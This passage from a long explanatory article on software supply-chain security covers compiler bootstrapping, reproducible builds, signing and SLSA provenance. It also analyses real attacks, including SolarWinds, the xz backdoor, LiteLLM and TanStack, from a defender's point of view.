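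He proposes two remedies. One is to run the test on a different kind of machine with a different operating system, so that the two sides have less in common. The other is to widen the meaning of "compiler". A defender can count the assembler, the linker or even the whole operating system as part of A, add their source code to S, and test them all together. This takes far more source code and far more control over the build, but an attacker usually can't know how much the defender will include.

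### A seed small enough to read

Diverse double-compiling tests an inherited binary but leaves it in place. The Bootstrappable Builds project aims to remove inherited binaries as far as possible. The Guix developer Janneke Nieuwenhuizen (2023) treats Thompson's attack in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* as a sign of a deeper problem, that people cannot build their tools entirely from source.

Guix used to start from a bootstrap seed that included a shell, GCC and the C library. According to the section *The Full-Source Bootstrap* in Guix's manual, these came to about 250 MB, and "auditing or even inspecting these is next to impossible". After earlier reductions, the developers replaced the last of these compiler binaries in 2023 with a 357-byte program. Guix builds more than 22,000 packages from it.

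The program, called hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, skips comments, and writes the byte each pair stands for. Its own source code is a text file of this kind. One line, for example, has the digits 58 and a comment explaining that this instruction fetches the number of arguments. When hex0 processes its own source file, it produces a copy of itself.

This is why Guix counts the seed as source code although it is a binary. The text and the binary contain the same bytes in the same order, so the binary can't contain anything that is missing from the text. A reader can confirm this by hand or with standard text tools on any computer, and can look up each instruction in the processor's handbook. Checking the seed at a minute per byte takes about six hours. At the same pace, checking 250 MB would take one person more than 2,000 years of full-time work.

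Guix then builds a series of programs, each able to handle a slightly more convenient language than the one before:

| Program | Language of its source code | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal digits | Turns each pair of digits into a byte |
| hex1 | hex0 | Lets the programmer mark places in the code with short labels |
| hex2 | hex1 | Allows longer labels and more kinds of address |
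| M0 | hex2 | Accepts names for instructions in place of numbers |
| cc_x86 | Assembly language | Compiles a small subset of C |
| M1 | Simple C | Does M0's job more fully |
| M2-Planet | Simple C | Compiles a larger subset of C |
| Mes | Simple C, about 5,000 lines | Runs programs in the language Scheme, among them a C compiler called MesCC |
| Tiny C | C | Compiles most ordinary C programs |
| GCC | C, and C++ in later versions | Compiles the rest of the system |

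(The manual lists M0 before hex2. The chain builds hex2 again later, in a fuller version.)

From Mes upwards, the route uses a lot of old software. MesCC compiles one version of Tiny C, which helps to build another version with 31 patches. That version compiles GCC 2.95.3, and after several more steps the chain reaches GCC 4.9.4. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8 in 2013, but the small compilers at the bottom can compile only C. The chain therefore goes through older versions of GCC, which need only C to build and include a C++ compiler. The C library has a similar problem, since building it has required Python since 2018. Nieuwenhuizen asks the maintainers of such packages to take more responsibility for how others can build them from nothing.

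Nobody has to trust an outside compiler binary in this chain. But the six hours cover only the seed. To be sure of the result, a person would still have to read the source code at every step, and GCC alone runs to millions of lines. Diverse double-compiling also leaves a defender with source code to read.

### What stays outside the chain

The 357-byte figure leaves out several things that have to be running before the first step. Guix starts each early build with a driver, a ready-made copy of the Scheme interpreter Guile. The driver takes up about 25 MiB, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. Nieuwenhuizen wrote to the other developers that it "is not used as a seed in anything that is built". That distinction is fair, since no part of Guile is meant to end up in the new compiler, but it matters less for security because the driver runs the build steps and handles the files, so it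 could change them.

The developers hope to replace Guile here with something smaller, perhaps Mes. In *GNU Mes 0.27 released*, a discussion of a later Mes release, a contributor named simon pointed out that this would shrink the driver without solving the underlying problem, since some binary must already exist to run the first build.

The chain also doesn't cover the Linux kernel, which loads every program in the chain and writes every file. A subverted kernel could in principle alter a new compiler when it is built. Nor does the chain cover the firmware and processor below the kernel. An attack at this level is harder than one hidden in a compiler, because the kernel would have to identify the right file among thousands of small steps. But the steps are easier to identify because they are public and always the same.

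A separate project, live-bootstrap, goes further and builds a running Linux system from the small seed. *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, a bachelor's thesis announced on the distribution's forum, describes using live-bootstrap to build a complete NixOS installation from source, including the package manager Nix. Because live-bootstrap produced only 32-bit x86 systems, the process first built a 32-bit Nix, then started a 64-bit Linux kernel and replaced Nix with a 64-bit version.

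### Where distributions stand in 2026

According to Guix's manual, the full-source bootstrap is available on 32-bit and 64-bit x86 processors, and work continues on ARM. Other processors are difficult because the old compilers in the middle of the chain don't support them. For example, GCC 2.95.3 doesn't support RISC-V, a newer processor design. Official support began only in a version of GCC that already needed a C++ compiler to build it, so programmers had to add RISC-V support to an older version. *Bootstrapping path discovered for RISC-V 64bit* (Zarraga, July 2024) reports a working path as far as GCC 9.

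NixOS developers merged a hex0 bootstrap into their package collection on 28 January 2026. In their chat log, NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), one developer confirmed that the ready-made bootstrap archives were gone on the platforms concerned. The change still had to go through staging, where large rebuilds wait before they reach users. Another message that day listed what NixOS would still need from outside: x86 hardware with its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that does the work of Nix, and the seed.

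That list applied to the standard build environment, but NixOS still used ready-made binaries to start the compilers for Rust and Go. An independent Rust compiler, mrustc, can be built without an existing Rust binary, but in January 2026 its current release supported only Rust 1.74. The developers estimated that they would have to build about 20 successive versions of the official compiler to reach the latest one, and every new release would lengthen the chain. For Go, the chain would grow by one version a year. A Rust program on NixOS can therefore still inherit a backdoor from a compiler binary, even though all the C software around it is built up from hex0. A defender also has little choice of T for a language like Rust.

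Most large distributions, such as Debian and Fedora, still build each new compiler with their existing compiler packages. For them, diverse double-compiling is the more realistic check in the short term, because it doesn't require changing how they build.

The two methods can also support each other. Camlboot, which Malka and colleagues mention as related work, builds the OCaml compiler from source through simpler implementations, then uses diverse compilation to check the result. The simple compilers at the bottom of such a chain have the properties Wheeler wants in T. They are small, few people would think of attacking them, and they were developed independently of the compiler under test.

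### Which of them would catch the tampered strip

The usual form of diverse double-compiling would miss the backdoor in strip, because the same tampered tool would process both A and Y.

The test would catch it if the defender counted strip as part of the compiler. S would then include the source code of strip, and A would include its binary. The defender can do the first compilation without running strip, since X doesn't have to match anything. That produces a new strip that no older copy has processed, and the second compilation can use it. Y then lacks the extra code, so it doesn't match A. But the defender needs to have thought of strip in advance, or to have included every tool that touches a finished file. The test machine's copies of patchelf, install and cp could do the same damage, so they should come from a different supplier.

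A full-source bootstrap would stop this attack even if nobody had suspected strip. The attack needs a ready-made strip at the start, but a chain that begins with hex0 builds its first strip from source code, with no earlier copy to infect it. The NixOS version in the experiment still started from ready-made programs. On a version that starts from hex0, the attacker would need another way in, such as the kernel, Nix itself or the published source code.

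But a user who switched from the old seed to a bootstrap of this kind would get clean programs without learning that the previous ones had been infected. To find that out, the user would have to compare the old binaries with the new ones, which amounts to diverse double-compiling with the bootstrapped toolchain as T. On NixOS this would take some preparation, because programs there contain the storage locations of the packages they use, and each location normally includes a hash that depends on what went into the build. Two clean builds from different seeds would therefore differ, for much the same reason that GCC's folder name spoiled Wheeler's first comparison.

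## Rebuilding a program to check that it matches its source

Even with a clean compiler, the program a user downloads may not match its published source code. Someone could have altered it on the build machine or replaced the finished file. Outsiders can check for this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who runs it with the same source, environment and instructions gets bit-for-bit identical output.

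### How the check works

The basic idea, as Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) explain in *Reproducible Builds*, is that several independent builders make the same program and compare what they get. For a package from the Linux distribution Debian, the check goes roughly like this:

1. Debian publishes the package, its source code and a .buildinfo file, which lists the exact versions of the tools and libraries on the build machine.
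2. Somebody with a different machine installs the same versions and runs the same build commands on the same source.
3. That person hashes the result and compares the hash with that of Debian's package.

If the two builds match, Debian's build machine added nothing to the program, unless an attacker tampered with both machines in the same way. When the builds differ, somebody has to find the cause.

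Like Wheeler's trial run, this check can't rule out tampering in a compiler that both machines use. The method also works for other steps that always give the same output from the same input, such as a deterministic conversion of a model's weights to lower precision.

### Why honest builds differ

Two honest builds of one program often give different files. Each of these causes is enough to change the hash:

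| What differs | How it gets into the file | What builders do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Many tools write the time of the build into their output | Set the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to a fixed time, which tools then use in place of the clock |
| Folder names | Compilers store the location of the source files | Use the same location on both machines, or have the compiler leave it out |
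| File order | File systems list the contents of a folder in different orders | Sort the list first |
| Archive details | Packages record each file's owner, permissions and modification time | Set these to standard values |
| Tool versions | A newer compiler or code generator writes different code | Record the exact versions and install them again |
| Random numbers and memory addresses | Some tools use them to name things or to choose an order | Fix the random numbers, or sort by something stable |

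Some of these are hard to spot. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025), the non-profit project that coordinates this work, passed on a report that two build programs, ninja and samurai, ordered some of their steps by the memory addresses where the computer happened to store certain data.

The project maintains diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files and shows where they differ. It also maintains disorderfs, a file system that deliberately varies details such as the order in which files are listed, so that developers notice when a build depends on them.

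### How much of Debian and Nix is reproducible

Debian has two reproducibility figures, from two tests. One is a stress test that builds each package under deliberately varied conditions. In mid-2026, the Reproducible Builds dashboard listed 37,469 source packages for forky, Debian's next release, on ordinary 64-bit PCs. Of these, 95.2% were reproducible, 3.4% were not, and 1.0% failed to build.

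The other test, at reproduce.debian.net, uses the .buildinfo files to recreate the packages that Debian ships. When Borisov wrote *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, it had reproduced over 98% of packages on every type of processor. Gevers (2026), a member of Debian's release team, wrote on a mailing list that some people call this the easy test, but he considers it the one that matters because it covers the binaries people use.

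In May 2026, Debian began to enforce reproducibility. According to *bits from the release team* (2026), Debian's software now keeps new packages that nobody can reproduce out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. The team allows exceptions, and Debian (2026) listed one that November for a Windows support library belonging to the Clang compiler.

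In *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) rebuilt 29 snapshots, from 2015 to 2024, of Nix, the package collection behind NixOS. They report that the share of packages matching the original files bit for bit rose from 35% in the early years to 93% in 2024. Nix has always recorded its build environments precisely, and nearly all the old packages could still be built, but a precise record was not enough by itself to make the rebuilt files identical. Dates inside the finished files were a major cause of the remaining differences.

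Packages can also become harder to rebuild as they age. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced. Only 83.7% still built, and most of the others failed because something they needed had disappeared. Of those that built, 94% still matched.

### Reproducible is not the same as verifiable

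Debian and Nix run their own builds, so they can keep a record of each one. Registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) mostly receive finished packages, which developers build on a laptop or a rented server. Even if a build is repeatable, an outsider may not know which source version, tools and commands the developer used.

In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish reproducible packages from verifiable ones. A package is verifiable if an outsider starting with only the published file can recover enough information to make an equivalent copy. They tested 34,005 packages from four registries. For each one, their program looked for the source repository and the commit (a saved state of the source code) behind the latest release. It then worked out which tools to install, rebuilt the package with the registry's standard commands,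 and compared the result with the published file.

They define four levels of equivalence:

- **L1:** the two packages are identical, byte for byte.
- **L2:** they contain the same files with the same contents, but the archive around them differs, for example in its timestamps or compression.
- **L3:** the remaining differences are all on a fixed list of things that should not affect how the program runs, such as generated metadata.
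- **L4:** the code differs but behaves in the same way.

The researchers counted the first three levels as verified and did not test for L4, because the necessary analysis can be unreliable. L3 already involves some judgement. Its list includes, for instance, generated _version.py files, which Python can run. The researchers treat an L3 match as evidence that a package corresponds to its source, but not as proof that every difference they ignored is harmless.

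The table gives results for packages without a provenance attestation, which is a signed statement of where, how and from what source a file was built. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that verified | Share of the sample verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
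| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The main obstacle was finding the source commit, rather than unstable builds. When the researchers built each package twice themselves, at least 93% of the pairs in every registry were identical. Crates.io did best partly because its packages can carry a file that names the commit. Elsewhere, a verifier often has to rely on tags, the labels such as "1.5.2" that developers attach to a commit when they release it. Matching by tag failed for 15% of the 2,984 PyPI packages in a study that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in July. Developers can also move or delete tags, and *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026) lists seven Nix packages that no longer build from source for this reason.

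The figures for whole registries would be lower, because the sample leaves out packages with no link to a public repository, which make up between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. But further effort could probably match some of the packages that the automatic verifier failed to match.

Packages with attestations did much better. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds completed, and 73.2% of those verified. The researchers also rebuilt the same packages without using the attestations, and the results were nearly as good. Using the recorded provenance added 3.6 percentage points on PyPI, 1.5 on npm and 0.8 on Crates.io, and it lowered the RubyGems figure by 0.9. Most of the advantage seems to come from the kind of project that publishes attestations, which tends to have a tidier build.

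To learn why packages failed to match exactly, the researchers examined 134 attested ones and identified 185 causes. Three kinds made up 61% of them:

- Build tools or dependencies had different versions (47 cases). The developer of a package called tidesurf had used version 3.2.3 of the code generator Cython. The rebuild installed 3.2.6, which wrote different C code.
- The developer's automated release process had edited the source before packaging it (38 cases).
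- The release process had generated extra files that the standard build commands do not produce (28 cases).

An AI coding agent did much of this analysis. It had to show that correcting a suspected cause made the files more similar, which is good evidence that the cause contributed but doesn't rule out other causes.

As a remedy, the researchers tried rerunning the developer's own release process for 210 packages, which improved the result for five. They think it would help more if the services that run these release processes recorded the exact tools and steps and included that record in the package.

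### Google's OSS Rebuild and the Python packages

Google announced OSS Rebuild, a service of this kind, in July 2025. It rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and Crates.io, ignores differences that its developers consider irrelevant, and publishes signed records of the results.

Solarin and colleagues ran OSS Rebuild and their own program on 600 popular packages. Their program verified 331 and OSS Rebuild verified 158. OSS Rebuild does not support half of the packages, but on the half it does support, their program still verified more, 191 to 99. OSS Rebuild verified more of the npm packages it supports, for which it has build instructions that people maintain by hand. The researchers were comparing their own program with a single version of OSS Rebuild, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

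A separate study from July 2026 looked only at Python. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, took 10,449 popular releases and tried to rebuild them with OSS Rebuild and with Oracle's tool macaron:

| Tool | Rebuilt | Rebuilds identical to the published file |
|---|---|---|
| macaron | 7,106 (68.0%) | 1,092 (15.4%) |
| OSS Rebuild | 5,908 (56.5%) | 1,131 (19.1%) |

Many of the mismatches were trivial. A Python package contains a list of the hashes of its own files, so if a tool writes its version number into a metadata file, the list changes too. The researchers wrote a program that ignores differences of this kind. It classified 60.2% of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's as equivalent to the published package, counting only rebuilds that started from matching source code.

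A rebuild can also finish but produce the wrong version. For version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun, macaron took the commit from the attestation. That commit had started the release process, which then changed the version number, so macaron built version 1.5.1 without reporting an error.

These gaps affect AI software. Solarin and colleagues cite the attack on LiteLLM, a library that translates between model providers, as one of several in which the published package differed from the reviewed source. Rebuilding is meant to catch such differences. But in the Python study, OSS Rebuild could not rebuild LiteLLM 1.83.13 because it did not support the package's build tool, and macaron failed on a later test release because a dependency was unavailable. Neither tool handles releases with compiled components, which rules out packages like PyTorch.

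Researchers disagree about whether to insist on identical bytes. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann argue that the Nix results make a looser standard unnecessary, while Solarin and colleagues call byte identity too coarse for registry packages. Each group's position fits the systems it studied, since Nix controls its builds and npm does not. Identical bytes are clearly safer where they are achievable, because nobody has to decide which differences are harmless.

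### SolarWinds: a source file swapped during the build

SolarWinds, an American company, sells network-management software called Orion to businesses and government agencies. In 2019, attackers broke into its network. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The attackers put a program called SUNSPOT on the machine that built Orion. Malka and colleagues recount in their paper on the tampered strip that SUNSPOT watched for the compiler and rewrote a source file during the build. It restored the original file afterward. The backdoor was therefore never in the company's source repository, and developers who read the code there could not have seen it. SolarWinds signed the finished software and sent it out as ordinary updates in the spring of 2020.

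Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version, but the attackers broke into far fewer of them. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own tools. *It's like flossing your teeth* (Fourné, Wermke and colleagues, 2023) calls the attack a tipping point in people's awareness of how much they trust build systems.

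Rebuilding is a good way to detect this attack. Building Orion from the repository on a clean machine would have produced a file without the backdoor, and its hash would not have matched the update's. But this check had three requirements. The rebuild had to run on a machine the attackers could not reach, because SUNSPOT would have made the same swap again on the original one. Orion's build had to be reproducible already, or the developers would probably have attributed the mismatch to timestamps. The rebuilder also needed the source code, which SolarWinds does not publish, so its customers could not have done the check themselves.

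### xz: a payload hidden in the release files

xz is a free compression program, and nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Malka (2025) describes the attack on it in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*. Over three years, somebody calling himself Jia Tan made useful contributions to xz, and used other identities to press its maintainer into accepting help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to change the code and publish releases.

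The backdoor had two parts. The malicious machine code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing xz. The commands that unpacked it were in a slightly altered build script, which existed only in the release archives that Jia Tan prepared and signed for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Many Linux distributions built xz from those archives. During the build, the script checked whether the machine looked like one of its targets, mainly Debian and Fedora, and if so added the hidden code to xz's library, liblzma.

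On those systems, the remote-login program ssh loads liblzma indirectly. The backdoor replaced a function that ssh uses to check login keys, so the holder of one particular key could run any command on the machine.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024. According to Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Freund noticed that ssh was using more processor time than usual on his Debian system and that logins were taking about half a second longer. By then the bad versions had reached the development editions of several distributions, but few stable ones.

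An ordinary rebuild would not have caught this backdoor, as Arch Linux developer Candau shows in the slides *Upstream package sources*. In January 2026 he rebuilt Arch's package of xz 5.6.1 from the same release archive, and the tool reported "Package is reproducible!" The result was correct, but it didn't reveal the backdoor because both builds had started from the malicious archive.

Malka instead proposes building xz once from the release archive and once from the repository, then comparing the resulting libraries. Comparing the source files directly would raise too many false alarms, because release archives often contain extra files, such as ready-made configuration scripts and manuals. Legitimate extra files should not change the finished library.

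Malka tried this on NixOS. For a clean version of xz, the two libraries were identical, as expected. They were also identical for the backdoored version, because the malicious script did not identify NixOS as a target and did nothing. The libraries differed only after he set a variable that the script checks for. The one from the release archive was then 258 KB instead of 210 KB, and it contained a function name that was missing from the other.

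The check would therefore not have detected the backdoor on NixOS as it was, and Malka concedes that his title is "a little bit catchy". It probably would have done so on Debian or Fedora, where the backdoor did activate, provided that their builds of xz were otherwise reproducible. An attacker who knew about the check could make the two builds match again by putting the altered script into the repository too. But anyone following the project could then see the script, which Jia Tan had taken trouble to avoid.

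Distributions can also avoid this gap by building from the public repository, which Candau wants them to do where possible. The database project PostgreSQL has made its release archives reproducible, so anyone can confirm that they come from the repository.

### Who rebuilds, and who acts on the result

Soon after the xz attack, the maintainer of Rust in the openSUSE distribution wrote in *Reproducible Builds* (2024) that reproducible builds "have no impact on the security of a supply chain" and cost a lot of time and money. The claim about security is too strong, because a rebuild would have exposed the kind of tampering that SolarWinds suffered. It is partly right, though, because rebuilding can't detect malicious source code, as in xz, or a tampered bootstrap seed that every rebuilder starts from.

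*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds benefit users only if independent verifiers rebuild the software and package managers warn users or refuse to install a program when the results disagree. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi, who wrote the paper, found very few such verifiers. The Go programming language is a good example of independent verification. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Andrew Ayer has checked more than 2,672 builds of its toolchain, and all of them matched.

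The verifier also has to check the file that users receive. In 2025, a developer of the messaging app Signal reported that Google's Play Store had begun making small changes to the app before delivering it. The changes were harmless, but the delivered app no longer matched a fresh build.

A tool called repro-threshold can now use the results to allow or block the installation of Debian packages. Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration in June in which the tool asked two independent rebuilders for a signed confirmation before allowing installation. An attacker would then have to subvert both rebuilders as well as Debian's own build machine.

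The installation succeeds only if everything the package depends on is reproducible too. If each package had an independent 98% chance of being reproducible, all 50 dependencies of a program would be reproducible only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). In practice the failures are not spread so evenly. The same report noted that every package in the basic container image for Debian's development version was by then reproducible.

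## What signatures and provenance records prove

When outsiders can't rebuild a program, they have to rely on signed statements about where it came from. The value of such a statement depends on who signed it and how much the signer could know.

### What a signature on a package shows

Debian builds packages on its own machines from source code that vetted contributors upload, then signs the result. A valid signature therefore shows that Debian built the package. On registries such as npm, anyone with an account can upload a finished package, so the registry's signature shows only that the file is the one somebody uploaded (Nesbitt, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, 2026). This protects against a tampered download server, but a release uploaded with a stolen credential gets the same signature as a genuine one.

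Attackers used such a credential to publish the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026. According to *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026), a group called TeamPCP first got malicious copies of Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities, into Trivy's normal download channels. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy as a security check on a machine that also held the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The tampered scanner copied the token from the machine's memory, and the attackers used it to upload two new versions of LiteLLM without needing access to its source repository.

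In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when LiteLLM's server started. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware was active even if no program used LiteLLM. The malware's targets included keys for AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A machine running LiteLLM is likely to hold several such keys, because the library connects to many providers.

Trivy was not a component of LiteLLM, so someone reviewing LiteLLM's dependencies could have missed it. It could do this damage because it ran alongside a publishing token that worked from any computer until someone revoked it. Several registries now let developers publish without storing such a token.

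### A modern release, step by step

The newer method is called trusted publishing. A project's owner tells the registry which automated job, in which source repository, may publish the package. Many projects combine this with Sigstore, a free signing system in which nobody has to store a signing key. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes its main parts. A typical release goes like this:

1. A build service such as GitHub Actions starts the release job and gives it an identity token. This is a short-lived signed message that names the repository and the job.
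2. The job creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking that key to that job. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
3. The job builds the package, and software on the build service writes a statement containing the package's hash and its origin. The job signs the statement with the private key and then throws the key away.
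4. The signature goes into Rekor, a public log, which records when it arrived.
5. The job shows the registry an identity token, and the registry accepts the upload.

Anyone who downloads the package can later check that the hash matches, that the certificate names the expected job, and that the signature dates from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. A project's owner can also search the public log for signatures that the project did not make.

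The statement usually follows a format called in-toto. It has a subject, which identifies one or more files by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains a claim about them. The claim might be that a test passed, that a person reviewed the code, or that the file was built in a certain way. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for builds, which lists the source repository, the commit and the build job. People can also sign AI model files this way.

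Registries use different predicates, so two packages that both "have attestations" may come with quite different evidence. On npm, a package with provenance has a SLSA build record and a separate record of its publication. PyPI's usual attestation records only which trusted publisher uploaded the file. Nesbitt found just one such record on a recent release of pip, Python's own package installer.

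Attestations can help investigators even after an attack has succeeded. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for computer vision. The first malicious releases came through the project's own release job and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded later releases with a leaked token, and those had no attestations, so investigators could tell the two routes apart.

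### The SLSA build levels

SLSA also grades build services, because a signed record is only as reliable as the system that produced it:

| Build level | What it requires | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Whoever wrote the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | The service, and every developer who can influence the build |
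| 3 | A service that also isolates builds and keeps its signing keys away from them | The service |

Level 2 is enough to stop some attacks. Suppose an attacker publishes a package under a name that a company uses internally, hoping the company's computers will download it by mistake. The attacker can't produce a signed record that names the company's repository, so a user who requires one will reject the package.

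At SLSA level 2, the code being built may be able to interfere with the build service's provenance record or with other builds. Level 3 adds the requirement that a build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, reach the service's secrets (such as the key that signs provenance), or change the environment of a later build.

A project on GitHub can reach SLSA level 3 by using a shared, reusable build job instead of writing its own. SLSA acknowledges that "the trust root moves rather than disappears", since the project's users then depend on whoever controls the shared job.

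### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. For each one, it normally gives the supplier, name, version and a unique identifier, and shows which other components depend on it. When somebody discovers a malicious release, a company with such lists can search them to find which of its products contain it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up a bill of materials. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, but manufacturers don't have to publish it. The act's main obligations, as adopted in 2024, apply from December 2027. In the United States, a law in force since 2023 requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to submit a bill of materials to the Food and Drug Administration.

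A bill of materials doesn't show whether the listed components are safe. The entry for the malicious LiteLLM release would just read "LiteLLM 1.82.7". A list of top-level dependencies can also omit most of what a program contains, and such lists usually leave out tools that ran only during the build, such as Trivy.

### TanStack: accurate records of malicious packages

TanStack is a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two per package, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). They did this without stealing a password or an npm token, and the malicious versions had cryptographically valid provenance.

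The attack began the day before, when someone proposed a change to TanStack's code. Anyone can do this on GitHub, and projects often test such proposals automatically. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran the proposed code with the project's permissions, which let the code put tampered files into a cache. Build jobs share this cache to avoid downloading the same components each time.

On 11 May, TanStack's maintainers accepted unrelated changes, which started the normal release job. The job loaded the tampered files from the cache, so the attackers' code ran inside it. The code read the job's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the malicious packages.

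The provenance correctly recorded TanStack's repository, its release job and its main branch, and that the build had run on GitHub's machines. The build service could record where the packages came from, but it could not detect that the maintainers hadn't intended to run some of the code in the job. Trusted publishing had removed the kind of long-lived token that the attackers stole from LiteLLM, but the release job still needed a way to prove its identity, and any code running inside the job could use the same method.

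The malware collected credentials from developers' computers and build machines, then used them to infect other packages. It soon reached more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack's own alerts missed it, and TanStack said the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

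Twenty minutes was too slow to protect Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code first ran on the company's machines at 19:21. The company replaced the credentials it believed had leaked, but missed one. An intruder used that credential to copy all the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company and an outside investigator found no tampering with the code delivered to users.

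### Whether TanStack's builds met level 3

Some early reports said that the malicious packages had met SLSA's level 3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cited the security company StepSecurity as saying that they carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". If the packages did meet level 3, the attack would have defeated the protections that level is supposed to provide.

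SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. TanStack's build broke all three level 3 rules because one job tampered with another's cache, the attackers' code persisted from one job to the next, and that code could reach the identity used for signing. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but it appears to be right on this point, because the published accounts of the attack describe exactly what its public rules forbid.

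A valid signature does not establish a build level. The provenance record names the build service, and the user has to know which level that service meets. More importantly, StepSecurity pointed out that provenance identifies the pipeline but doesn't show whether it was "behaving as intended".

SLSA says that a level 3 service would have prevented the cache tampering. It would not have fixed the unsafe job that ran a stranger's code with TanStack's permissions, which attackers could also have used in other ways, for instance to steal publishing credentials. SLSA's own account of what build provenance cannot show includes:

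- whether the code that ran was the code the developer meant to run
- whether the source code and build settings are free of malicious intent
- whether the conditions that start a job, and the permissions it has, are safe
- whether the source code contains known vulnerabilities
- whether somebody has compromised the program's dependencies

Users can set stricter rules for the records they accept, but a rule requiring the expected repository, job and build service would have let the malicious TanStack packages through. A better clue was that both release jobs failed because of the broken tests, yet packages appeared on npm while they ran. According to SLSA, an alert for this combination could have revealed the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a job succeeded.

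An independent rebuild would also have exposed the difference, as long as the rebuilder did not use TanStack's cache.

### Worms that publish packages

A worm is malware that spreads by itself from one computer or package to another. On npm, a typical worm runs when a developer installs an infected package. It searches the computer for publishing credentials, then uses them to release infected versions of that developer's own packages.

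The Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 and became the model for many later worms. A new version followed in November. The attackers who hit TanStack called their campaign Mini Shai-Hulud. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security company Socket dated the start of the campaign to 29 April 2026 and suspected TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack. The campaign affected PyPI as well as npm.

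A worm called ChainDrop followed on 4 August. By the next day it had infected more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installations a month, as Muncaster reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). The two billion figure is for installations of these packages in general, not of the infected versions.

The attackers had taken over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. They added malicious files directly to the main branch and immediately made a release, which again had valid provenance. Isolated builds would not have helped, because the build service correctly built the code it was given. An independent rebuild from the same commit would also have contained the malware.

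The three attacks of 2026 therefore call for different checks:

| Attack | What the attackers controlled | Provenance of the malicious release | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | A publishing token | The token alone could not produce any | Insisting on provenance, or rebuilding from source |
| TanStack, May | Code running inside the release job | Valid | Isolated builds, or rebuilding from source |
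| ChainDrop, August | The source code | Valid | Insisting that a second person review each change |

Requiring provenance works only if the project's genuine releases have it. For the last row, SLSA has added requirements for source code. A signed record can now show whether a project's review rules were active when a change went in, and who was involved. An attacker with one stolen account would then need a second person to review the change, or would leave evidence that nobody had. Review stops the attack only if the reviewer notices the malicious code.

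On 2 October, GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix for a weakness in trusted publishing, almost four months after Bloom Security found and reported it. As Adebayo describes in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026), npm had identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent number. Names on GitHub can change hands, so a new owner of an old name could have gained the right to publish. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages.

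Bloom also estimated that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, and up to about 350 on a developer's machine. Bloom sells protection against this risk, so its figures need some caution. But a worm that runs at installation spreads more easily when software chooses and installs packages without a person checking each one.

### The cryptography underneath

These attackers all got the real system to sign for them, so none of them had to forge a signature. But every check in this section assumes that forgery is practically impossible, and two disclosures in December 2026 concerned that assumption.

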